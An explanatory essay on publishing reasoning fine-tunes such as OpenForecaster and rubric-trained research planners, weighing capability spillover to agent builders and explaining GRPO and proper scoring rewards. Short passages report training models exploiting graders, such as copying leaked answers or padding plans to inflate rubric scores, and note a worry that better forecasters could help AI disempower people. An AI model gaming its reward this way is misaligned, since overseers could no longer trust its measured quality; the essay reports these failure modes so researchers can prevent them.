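# Publishing specialized reasoning fine-tunes: what agent builders can reuse, and what closed distribution changes

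## The argument for avoiding frontier APIs, and how publication could undo it

A specialized reasoning fine-tune is a language model that a developer has trained further to reason better at one kind of task, such as forecasting, literature research or decision support. The usual alternative is a frontier API, where the developer's software sends text to a leading laboratory's servers, gets text back and pays by the amount of text. The developer never holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning a model outside the laboratory requires its weights, so the developer starts from an open-weight model. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes these as models that anyone can download, run and build on.

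Some developers choose the fine-tune over a frontier API because they do not want to help the leading laboratories build agents. Agents are language model systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. But if these developers publish their fine-tune, anyone who trains or assembles agents can use it. This may cause a capability spillover, an improvement in other people's AI systems that results from work done for a different purpose, and it may be larger than the one they left the API to avoid.

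### Prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who prompts a model writes instructions, adds relevant documents and relies on the model's general ability, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone who has the file containing them can use the improvement.

Mantic, a forecasting company, has tried both off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models, and described the results in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. In earlier tournaments, Mantic gave an off-the-shelf model a summary of research that search agents had gathered on each question. It later trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". It tested the trained model on one quarter's questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, using a score on which always answering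 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the frontier models in the comparison. Without the gathered research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7. A developer who publishes only the weights therefore withholds part of what makes the system perform well.

Mantic used reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes, which needs no worked examples of good reasoning. The model writes out some reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with the known result and assigns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. If the question is 17 × 24, a final answer of 408 earns 1 and a final answer of 398 earns 0, regardless of the reasoning before it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*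 (2026) defines the reward this way. Forecasting suits the method because events eventually settle the questions. A developer can use events that happened after the model's training data ends, since their outcomes are already known but the model hasn't seen them.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the algorithm samples a group of answers from the model, scores each, and subtracts the group's mean score:

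advantage of an answer = its reward − mean reward of the group

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the words of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. GRPO was attractive because it removes the need for a second network of similar size, which PPO, an older algorithm, trains to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead. However, according to the textbook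 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often needs far more samples per question, since an answer's value depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

A forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong, so forecasting needs a different reward. The Brier score for a yes/no question is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

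Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

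For training, the developer reverses the score so that higher is better, for instance by taking one minus the squared error. Forecasts of 80% and 75% for an event that happened then earn 0.96 and about 0.94, whereas a right-or-wrong reward would have tied them. Thinking Machines reports that ties almost never occur with this reward, which let Mantic work with groups of only eight. Mantic also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, the paper behind the openly published forecasting model OpenForecaster, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also dropped this step, because updates are steadier without it when rewards in a group are close together.

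### Why some people want reasoning tools to come first

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the fullest case for building such tools early. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its article identifies AI applications that could lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These applications are tools for working out what is true and what will happen, tools for negotiating and verifying agreements, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated safety research.

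The argument depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. Markets will eventually supply most of these applications, but markets have gaps and take time. Deliberate effort might bring forward a commercially obvious application by weeks or months, and a neglected one by years. When AI is improving fast, capabilities can change a lot in a few months, so a small push might put a risk-reducing capability ahead of the risk-generating one it is meant to counter. A group can also do this without anyone else's consent. Forethought suggests, among other things, curating datasets for particular tasks and defining ways to grade performance on them, since good task data is scarce and AI improves fastest at tasks that can be graded.

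The plan works only if someone can improve one kind of capability without improving the rest. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), distinguishes understanding and predicting the world from building new technology. He says building usually has faster feedback, more precise mathematics and more modular problems, while understanding relies on messy evidence from many fields and has to correct for political bias. He acknowledges exceptions to all of these differences, and suspects, without confidence, that strengthening understanding relative to building would be good.

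One worry is that any such work speeds up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that this depends on the application. A negotiation tool is peripheral to AI progress. It might add to hype and investment, but it also draws talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. Automating research in one field, however, could help automate it in another. For such applications, Forethought would weigh the acceleration against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

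Forecasting is harder to classify. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) shares the hope for tools that improve decisions. But she concedes that better forecasters might make AI systems better planners, which she thinks could lead to AI systems disempowering people. She replies that any hype from these projects is insignificant next to the billions already going into AI, that developers can favor safer projects such as fact-checkers, and that the benefits could justify some acceleration. The comparison with total investment is a fair answer to the concern about hype but a weaker answer to the one about planning, because a technique that works can spread easily even if a small project found it.

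The opposite worry is that the work will be futile, because companies may build the same tools with more money or the next generation of models may make them obsolete. Forethought accepts that most accelerations will fade, but argues that a temporary one can still matter at a critical moment. It also advises prioritizing things that outlast a particular model, such as high-quality datasets, over scaffolding built around one. That is sensible advice for the toolmaker, but such datasets are also useful to anyone else training a model.

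Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on accelerating such applications, while Qureshi would begin with a few hundred people. Neither figure depends on avoiding frontier APIs, which is a further commitment with its own reasons. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends seeking support from frontier companies, among others, because the best tools may soon need large computing budgets.

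### Reasons for avoiding a frontier API

The simplest argument for avoiding frontier APIs is about revenue. *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is a bad idea to send money to a company pursuing something the customer worries about. A reply in *Jacob Watts's quick takes* treats the sum as trivial, since anyone troubled by a $20 monthly subscription could more than offset it by giving $10 a year to a fund for long-term causes. A company running millions of forecasts pays far more than $20, so the size of the bill matters, but the principle is the same. Unlike merely cancelling, choosing an open model may also put pressure on the frontier laboratories' margins. *Are open models catching up*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, observes that those margins would suffer badly if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price.

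Usage data could be worth more to the provider than the fee. A forecasting tool sends its provider hard questions, background research and sometimes corrections, the sort of task-specific material that Forethought calls crucial for training and hard to get. Whether the provider may train on it depends on the contract. Even if the contract forbids training, the provider can still see how much customers use the service, and often roughly what they use it for.

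Demand has value to a provider beyond the revenue it brings. A commenter in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* guesses that subscriptions matter to OpenAI mainly as a sign of growth and of "willingness to pay". That makes it unclear whether even free use benefits the company. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion of a campaign to abandon ChatGPT, a free-tier user asks whether leaving would help OpenAI by saving it computing costs or hurt it by shaking investors' confidence. These are forum users' guesses about investors, and nobody in those exchanges offers a measurement.

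Dependence on a provider concerns the toolmaker more than the laboratory. A provider can raise its price, or change or withdraw the model behind the tool. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that excessive caution about open releases would leave users and businesses reliant on paywalled services from a handful of firms. A developer who holds the weights can keep running the same model for as long as it is useful. The loss in quality need not be large. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability.

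A developer who publishes the fine-tune still pays the laboratory nothing, sends it no customer data and depends on it no more than before. But if the developer avoided frontier APIs so as not to strengthen agents, publishing can defeat that aim, because agent builders can reuse the files.

### The reversal argument

The case that publication undoes the reason for avoiding the API has four premises.

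1. The fine-tune contains a reasoning gain that is not confined to its task.
2. Publication puts the gain in a form that agent builders can use.
3. Agent builders would not otherwise have had the gain soon.
4. The help to agents exceeds both the spillover avoided by leaving the API and the benefit to users of the tool.

The last premise makes two comparisons, and one can hold without the other. If the help to agents exceeds the avoided spillover, the developer has strengthened agents more by publishing than it would have by paying for the API, which defeats the original purpose. The release might still be worthwhile, for example if a public forecasting model spared several governments serious mistakes. The argument counts against the release as a whole only if the help to agents also outweighs the benefit to users.

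Experiments can test whether the gain is confined to its task by comparing the fine-tune with the model it started from on tasks absent from its training, ideally agent tasks that involve tools and many steps. A gain on a closely related task is weaker evidence of broader improvement. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on English mathematics questions raised accuracy on a Chinese mathematics benchmark from 84.6% to 88.8%, which shows improvement across languages but is little evidence of improvement at operating a computer. Whether the gain is confined also matters to people who want reasoning tools to arrive first. If training a forecaster improves agents just as much, the developer has not changed the order in which capabilities arrive, even before publishing anything.

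Agent builders can use what the developer puts online, within the terms of its license. The evidence here is technical and covers whether others have managed to combine the weights with their own models, train them further, or run the published recipe on a new task, and at what cost.

Whether agent builders would soon have had the gain anyway depends partly on which comparable models, datasets and methods were already public, and on how quickly outsiders reproduce a result once they know it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples of fast reproduction. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Epoch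 AI doubts that such borrowing can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, so imitating one method quickly does not mean catching up overall.

The final weighing requires estimating three things on a common scale: API spending and what it funds at the laboratory, the improvement in agents, and the improvement in decisions made with the tool. It also depends on how bad faster progress in agents would be, and Forethought notes that people disagree about how seriously to take that concern. Measurement can reduce the uncertainty about this premise but probably can't settle it.

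The answers also depend on who uses the release. Frontier laboratories, which the developer meant to avoid helping, already have stronger models and little use for a small model's weights, but they could apply a good dataset or reward at a much larger scale. They are also the recipients most able to produce such a dataset or reward themselves.

People who build agents on open models can use the weights directly, most easily when their agent runs on the same base model. They range from hobbyists to companies with paying customers, and many could not afford to repeat the training. Helping them has a mixed effect on the frontier laboratories because, as SemiAnalysis suggests, better open models may also take business from closed ones. A developer who mainly fears power concentrating in a few companies might welcome that, but one who fears capable agents regardless of who runs them would not.

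Academic groups typically have less computing power, so published data and code can save them a lot of work. Some will use the release to study forecasting or safety, and others to build better agents. They publish their findings, so an improvement made at a university can reach a frontier laboratory or an open-model company a few months later, even if neither has used the original release.

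## What an open forecasting release contains

Chandak and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and other research centers in Tübingen published OpenForecaster in December 2025. The 8-billion-parameter model answers open-ended questions about the future, such as who will become prime minister of a country, and gives a probability that its answer is right. The group released the weights, the training questions and the code. They also reported what happened when they left out or changed individual steps, which helps readers identify the steps that produced the improvement.

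### Turning news into questions

Training a forecaster takes a large number of questions with known outcomes. Earlier projects mostly took theirs from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, but people write those questions by hand, so there are few of them. Most also have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get about half right with bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning. The topics are also skewed toward cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sports on Kalshi. Chandak and colleagues used news articles instead, because newspapers report new events every day.

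The starting corpus was 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% and the Hindustan Times 32%, and the rest came from the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN. All the articles came from Common Crawl's news archive, which offers free monthly snapshots that do not change afterwards. Live search would have been riskier because publishers update articles after the stated date, and even the ranking of results can reveal what happened later.

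DeepSeek-v3, an open-weight model, wrote up to three questions for each article. Each question came with background, rules for deciding the answer, a resolution date (the date by which the answer is known) and the answer, copied from the article. In one example from the paper, the question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. Llama-4-Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, then checked and edited the questions, and most were discarded.

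| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write up to three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Drop questions that fail the validity checks | 295,274 |
| Keep only the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop questions with numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Drop questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

Questions most often failed the validity checks because the article did not clearly settle them. The final dataset, OpenForesight, keeps 7% of the questions that DeepSeek-v3 wrote and cost about $2,200 to make. To check its quality, the group gave another model, Qwen3-32B, each question with its source article. It answered 95% correctly, so nearly all the recorded answers follow from the articles.

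Leaked answers were a bigger problem than the table suggests. More than 40% of the questions that Llama-4-Maverick picked as the best still contained the answer, although DeepSeek-v3 had been told not to include it. If the background to the Ukraine question had mentioned Svyrydenko's nomination, for example, a model could have earned the reward by copying her name. Llama-4-Maverick fixed or rejected about 90% of these cases, and a text search for the answer caught the rest.

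The group tested the value of this cleaning by training Qwen3-8B, the model that became OpenForecaster, on three versions of the data with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved it. With every filter applied, 10,000 questions gave higher accuracy and a better Brier score than the 30,000, with a third of the training steps. Those 10,000 questions all came from Forbes, so some of the difference could be due to the source if the larger sets also drew on other publications. The source is less likely to explain why the unfiltered questions made the model worse. The group later retitled the work *Curating the Future* for ICML, a machine learning conference, and according to its summary, careful curation is what makes the data useful.

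An agent builder with the same news archive and a standard GRPO program would therefore still need a good method for turning articles into training questions. Simply asking a language model to write questions about each article would have produced a dataset that makes models worse.

### Training the model

Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chandak and colleagues trained it with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each question. They added zero to five news passages to each question so the model would learn to handle different amounts of information. A separate model chose the passages closest in meaning to the question from an archive of about a million articles. It searched only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date, so the passages are unlikely to report the outcome.

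Retrieved news helped every model tested, raising accuracy by 9% to 18% on 207 validation questions from the Guardian. The benefit leveled off at about five passages. Someone who downloads OpenForecaster's weights but supplies no news should therefore expect worse forecasts than the paper reports.

Open-ended answers also need a grader that can recognize "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same answer. During training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, compared each answer with the recorded one. The group used a different grader, Llama-4-Scout, for the evaluations, in case the forecaster had learned to exploit the first one's mistakes. The two graders agreed about 97% of the time, and when the group read the answers itself, it agreed with the graders more than 95% of the time.

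Free-form questions were not enough by themselves. In one experiment the group trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-form questions, on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold, or on 10,000 of each. The free-form questions raised accuracy on open-ended forecasting from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The Manifold questions improved performance on Metaculus but hardly helped on open-ended questions. The mixture helped with both. For the final run the group added about 2,000 Metaculus questions to OpenForesight and found that these had to go in separate batches, because spreading them evenly through the data would have put fewer than ten in each batch of 256.

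The final training run made five passes through the data on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and took about 1,000 GPU-hours. All of the group's experiments together took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

Before reinforcement learning, the OpenForecaster team also tried training Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning that Grok-3-Mini, a closed model from xAI, had written for 10,000 questions. After the usual reinforcement learning, this version was more accurate and much better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often it was right, although its Brier score was slightly lower. The examples cost $15. OpenForecaster does not use them, but the team paid about $800 for OpenAI's and xAI's models to write and check the test questions.

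### The reward

The usual Brier score is for questions with a fixed set of outcomes, and an open-ended question does not have one. Chandak and colleagues ask the model for its best answer and for the probability *q* that this answer is right. They then score it as follows:

score if the answer is right = 1 − (*q* − 1)²

score if the answer is wrong = −*q*²

Higher scores are better. A certain and correct answer scores 1, a certain and wrong one scores −1, and stating a probability of zero scores 0 whatever the answer is. In one example from the paper, the model never answered correctly, but it became less confident in its wrong answers during training. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff, and the right answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. After 400 steps, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence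 and scored −0.36. After 800 steps, it was still wrong but scored −0.09, which corresponds to 30% confidence.

Like the ordinary Brier score, this one rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p* × [1 − (*q* − 1)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. At that point it comes to *p*². An honest forecaster with a 90% chance of being right therefore expects to earn 0.81, and one with a 50% chance expects 0.25.

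On hard questions, however, *p*² is tiny. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it says so. A right answer earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and a wrong one costs 0.01, so the expected score is

0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

The model could instead answer "Unknown" with a probability of zero and score 0. Guessing scores only a hundredth of a point higher on average, and nine times out of ten it scores lower. With eight answers per question, there will often be groups in which every real guess is wrong and "Unknown" scores best, and GRPO will then make "Unknown" more likely.

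To address this, the group added 1 to the reward for a right answer. The guess with a 10% chance now earns 1.19 if it is right and still loses 0.01 if it is wrong, for an expected reward of 0.11. "Unknown" still earns 0. The extra point does not depend on *q*, so 10% is still the best probability for the model to state. But a lucky guess now counts for more, which affects how much the model learns from hard questions.

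The experiments fit this explanation. After training on the adapted Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. With the extra point for correctness, it did so on about 4%, and its accuracy was higher. When only correctness was rewarded, the model had no incentive to state sensible probabilities, and its Brier score fell below 0, which is worse than stating a probability of zero every time.

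Chandak and colleagues credit the Brier part to Damani and others, who had already used it as a training reward in other domains. They add one term and evidence that it helps. An agent builder can copy the term in a line of code.

### How well it forecasts

The main test used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, after Qwen3's release. The questions came from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions, and the group selected them from an initial 1,000 using a search-enabled model and a final check by hand. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, the model Mantic started from. OpenForecaster answered 33% of the questions correctly, more than Qwen3-235B but slightly fewer than some other large models.

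On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark, the model was the most accurate by a wide margin and had close to the best Brier score. It did less well on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where it beat DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick, but gpt-oss-120b was clearly better than all three.

The tests are small, so the scores are imprecise. With 302 questions, an accuracy of 33% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, and with 86 questions the margin can be twice that. Comparisons between models on the same questions are somewhat more precise, but small differences in score are still weak evidence for ranking them. The improvement over the original Qwen3-8B is better supported because it appeared on several sets of questions. Training on the same data also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model, by about 25 percentage points, though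 that model started from a low accuracy and had no earlier reinforcement learning.

The evidence on consistency is less clear. A forecaster is inconsistent if its probabilities contradict each other, for instance if it gives a higher probability to two events both happening than to one of them happening at all. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of such contradictions for questions about events up to 2028, but its detailed results give 15% and 4%. The lower figures are safer to use because they come with a full breakdown. In that breakdown, training made the model much better at questions combining two events but worse at negation, where the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Negation violations rose by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other.

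Training helped more with some subjects than others. On the Guardian questions, accuracy on world news rose from 21.7% to 33.3%, though on only 20 questions, while accuracy on 37 sports questions stayed at 43.2%. The model often erred by choosing a famous name. Asked who Chelsea would play in the round of 16 at the 2025 Club World Cup, it picked Bayern Munich because they were the stronger team in the group, but the correct answer was Benfica. Training also improved the model's calibration on general benchmarks outside forecasting, which is different from improving its ability to act.

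The paper describes the larger models that OpenForecaster matches as proprietary, and names gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-Mini. Only Grok-3-Mini is closed. Anyone can download the other two, as well as Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Maverick. In an earlier NeurIPS abstract, Chandak and colleagues made the narrower claim that their model was on par with gpt-oss-120b. This matters for the reversal argument because agent builders who wanted forecasts of this quality could mostly have had them already from a larger open model. OpenForecaster gave them similar quality on much smaller hardware, and a way to improve other models. The comparison also leaves out models with training data from May 2025 or later, because that data might contain the answers to the test questions, so it gives no direct evidence of how OpenForecaster compares with newer models.

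### A second release with fewer parts

In January 2026 Lightning Rod Labs, a company with a platform for generating forecasting data, published a similar project, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size of OpenForecaster, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. Each question had a cutoff date, and the model received only articles published by then. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the outcome from later articles. It could still misjudge the outcome, but it could not favor a persuasive answer because it never saw the forecasts.

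They used GRPO with four answers per question and a different reward, the log score:

reward = log(*p*) if the event happens, and log(1 − *p*) if it does not

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes extreme confidence much more when the forecast is wrong. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that does not happen loses 1.6 points, and one who gives 99.9% loses 6.9. The Brier penalty is never more than 1. Turtel and colleagues kept the probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% because a wrong forecast of exactly 100% would have an infinite penalty.

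On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score (lower is better) by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.211. Calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell by about half. On 500 test questions from the company's own generator, the Brier score improved less, from 0.243 to 0.198.

The 27% gain is less impressive given the starting point. Answering 50% to every question earns a Brier score of 0.25, and Qwen3-32B was barely better than that before training. Its log score was slightly worse than answering 50% would have earned. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to be less overconfident. The trained model's lead over Qwen3-235B is more informative, though Qwen3-235B had no training in forecasting either. The company also asked the untrained Qwen3-32B for seven forecasts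 per question and took the median. This gave a Brier score of 0.239 on Metaculus and a slightly worse score than before on the company's own questions, so repeated sampling does not explain the gain.

Turtel and colleagues published the weights and the training data. They also describe their data generation platform as publicly available, but their link goes to the website of the company, Lightning Rod. The company's tutorial, *build a labeled forecasting dataset from real world news in 10 minutes*, shows a hosted service with an estimated cost for each run. Outsiders can use the service to make new questions, but this doesn't give them the program itself. OpenForecaster's generator is available as code, and the paper includes its prompts. The code page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *OpenForecaster* (2026), lists programs for generating questions, collecting them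 from prediction markets and training the model. All of it is under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. *OpenForecaster-8B* (2025), a listing by the model hosting company Featherless, gives the same license for the weights.

Mantic shared less than either of them, since it described its training publicly but kept the resulting model private.

### Which parts keep their value

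A release like OpenForecaster has six parts that someone else could reuse. They do not all age at the same rate.

| Part | OpenForecaster | Future-as-Label | When a newer base model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | Lose value |
| Dataset | 52,183 free-form questions | 5,120 yes-or-no questions | Loses value once the new model's training data covers the events |
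| Question generator | Code and prompts | Hosted service | Keeps its value while news is available |
| Reward | Correctness plus adapted Brier score | Log score | Keeps its value |
| Training settings | Code and a detailed list | The main settings | Keep some value but may need adjusting |
| Negative results | Tests of filtering, rewards and question types | Little gain from repeated forecasts | Mostly keep their value |

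The weights become outdated because the training improved only one model. A better base model may forecast as well without any special training, and someone who wants the best forecaster will then start from it. Accuracy also declined gradually for the models in OpenForecaster's test from May to August 2025, as the events got further from their training data. Retrieved news can offset some of this decline, but not the disadvantage of a weaker base model.

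The dataset ages for a different reason, which is that newer models' training data may contain the answers. A model trained on text from 2026 may recall who became Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025 instead of forecasting it, and the reward would then reinforce recall. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed forecasting dataset loses value as newer base models come into use, so they present the method for making questions first and their own dataset as one use of it. They were still willing to train on some events that Qwen3's training data might already have covered, and the questions remain useful for older models.

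The question generator can replace the dataset. Given this month's news, it produces questions whose answers no existing model has seen, and it improves when the models inside it do. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which the group used to write the Guardian questions, produced a usable question from about 40% of the articles, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-v3 in the training set, but it cost around ten times as much. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that also trains on questions made from daily news, although it may not use OpenForecaster's code. The weak point of this approach is the supply of articles. Reuters and the Associated Press already block Common Crawl, and many other established outlets began to do so in 2025. A company with news licenses would have less trouble getting articles than a small team.

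The reward does not depend on the base model, because computing it requires only an answer, a probability and a grader. The training settings depend partly on the base model. A suitable learning rate or batch size can change with model size, but advice such as keeping yes-or-no questions in separate batches is likely to apply more widely.

Negative results are easy to overlook because there is no file to download. The next team can learn from them not to train on unfiltered questions, not to reward correctness alone and not to bother sorting the questions by date, since this made no notable difference. The final OpenForecaster run took about a twentieth of the project's total computing time, so a team that follows the published recipe can skip most of the rest. Chandak and colleagues benefited in the same way from earlier work led by Turtel. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found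 that standard GRPO-style training on forecasting questions could lead to extreme overconfidence, gibberish or a complete collapse of training. Its remedy included no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation, and Chandak and colleagues cited this work when they dropped the same step for OpenForecaster.

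## Research and decision-support releases

OpenForecaster and Future-as-Label could score each forecast against an event that had already happened. A research plan or literature review has no such outcome to check. Carrying out every plan would be slow and expensive, and there are many good ways to review a literature. Developers of research tools therefore score the output against a rubric, a list of what a good answer to that question should contain. Decision-support tools pose a different problem, because the best choice depends on what the user stands to lose as well as on what is likely to happen.

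### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta's AI laboratory and several universities and institutes trained models to write research plans. The model receives a research goal with some constraints and writes a plan of up to 750 words, which a human researcher can refine.

The goals came from published papers. For each paper, Llama-4-Maverick wrote up to three candidate examples, each with a goal, 15 rubric items and a summary of the paper's solution. Claude-4-Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, cut each rubric to 10 items and picked the best example. The machine learning set has 6,872 training goals, and the group made similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight fields.

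One goal is to build a system that improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. Half of its rubric items check requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, and the other half check features that appear in the original paper but not in the goal, such as a way to decide when to stop revising.

The reward takes four steps to compute:

1. The model writes eight plans for the same goal.
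2. A frozen copy of the original model, which also has the rubric and the paper's solution, lists each plan's weaknesses and then checks the rubric items one by one.
3. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines. These ask for specific detail, a justified rationale and reasonable cost, among other things.
4. The reward is the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan is too long or badly formatted.

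A plan that satisfies six of ten items earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it exceeds the word limit. The limit is needed because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy an item. GRPO then compares the eight rewards as it would compare the rewards for eight forecasts.

The grader is the model that training started from, so it is no more capable than the plan writer was at the start. It can still give useful feedback because it has the rubric, which the plan writer does not. Checking whether a plan includes a particular control experiment is easier than coming up with the experiment.

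In tests on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, this training raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude-4-Sonnet. Removing either the rubrics or the general guidelines lowered the result to about 20%. Training the model to imitate the papers' solutions instead reduced the share from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model picked up the solutions' style but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal.

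### What training on research plans improved

For the main test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from Qwen3-30B before and after training. Three experts assessed each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. The average score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts found the trained model's plans more thorough and more likely to produce good results, but usually considered the original model's plans clearer and more feasible.

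That complexity probably comes from the grader, which was poor at judging cost. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but the scores from Claude-4-Sonnet no longer kept up. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores, so the group used the version from step 100. Anyone repeating this training needs an independent check to know when to stop, which here was a frontier model accessed through an API.

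Goel and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over between fields. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on the general preprints, where it beat the model trained on those preprints. This suggests the training taught general features of a good plan. But three frontier models graded the plans, and in machine learning their majority verdicts agreed only weakly with those of the human experts (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No experts assessed the other fields. The size of the gain within each field is also uncertain, since the paper's abstract gives 12–22% and its results section 10–15%.

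These gains are all in writing plans. Nobody carried the plans out, and the models had no search tools and ran no code. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mostly draw out abilities the model already had. GPT-5-Thinking still wrote much better plans than any other model they tested, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b also did well.

The group released the dataset, with its goals, rubrics and reference solutions, and printed its prompts in the paper, but did not announce a release of the trained weights. Even so, within about eight months, *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had reused the general guidelines as part of its own reward and the machine learning test set as one of its benchmarks. It calls research planning "the decisive capability of AI scientists", meaning systems that automate discovery.

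Wang and colleagues also found a weakness in earlier rubric datasets. Between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could earn part of its reward by paraphrasing the question. Some overlap is deliberate when the task includes following stated constraints, but it makes the reward a poorer measure of planning. PaperGym reduces the overlap to 3.7% by taking each question from a paper's goal and background and basing the criteria on the paper's methods and experiments. Training Qwen3-8B on the new data with four GPUs raised its average on five research benchmarks by 4.8 points. The team released 20,000 examples and the program that makes them, so an agent builder who wants a planning reward can start from this version without the original developers' approval.

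### DR Tulu, a research model trained to search

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the research as well as write it up. The project involved the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities. DR Tulu and OpenForecaster both started from Qwen3-8B, but they work very differently.

Given a question, DR Tulu can write out reasoning, call a tool or give its final answer. Its tools search the web, open web pages and find passages in scientific papers. After each call, the software adds the result to the model's context and the model chooses its next action. It can make up to 10 calls before writing a report with citations to specific passages. DR Tulu is therefore already an agent, whereas Goel's plan writer produces one document for someone else to act on.

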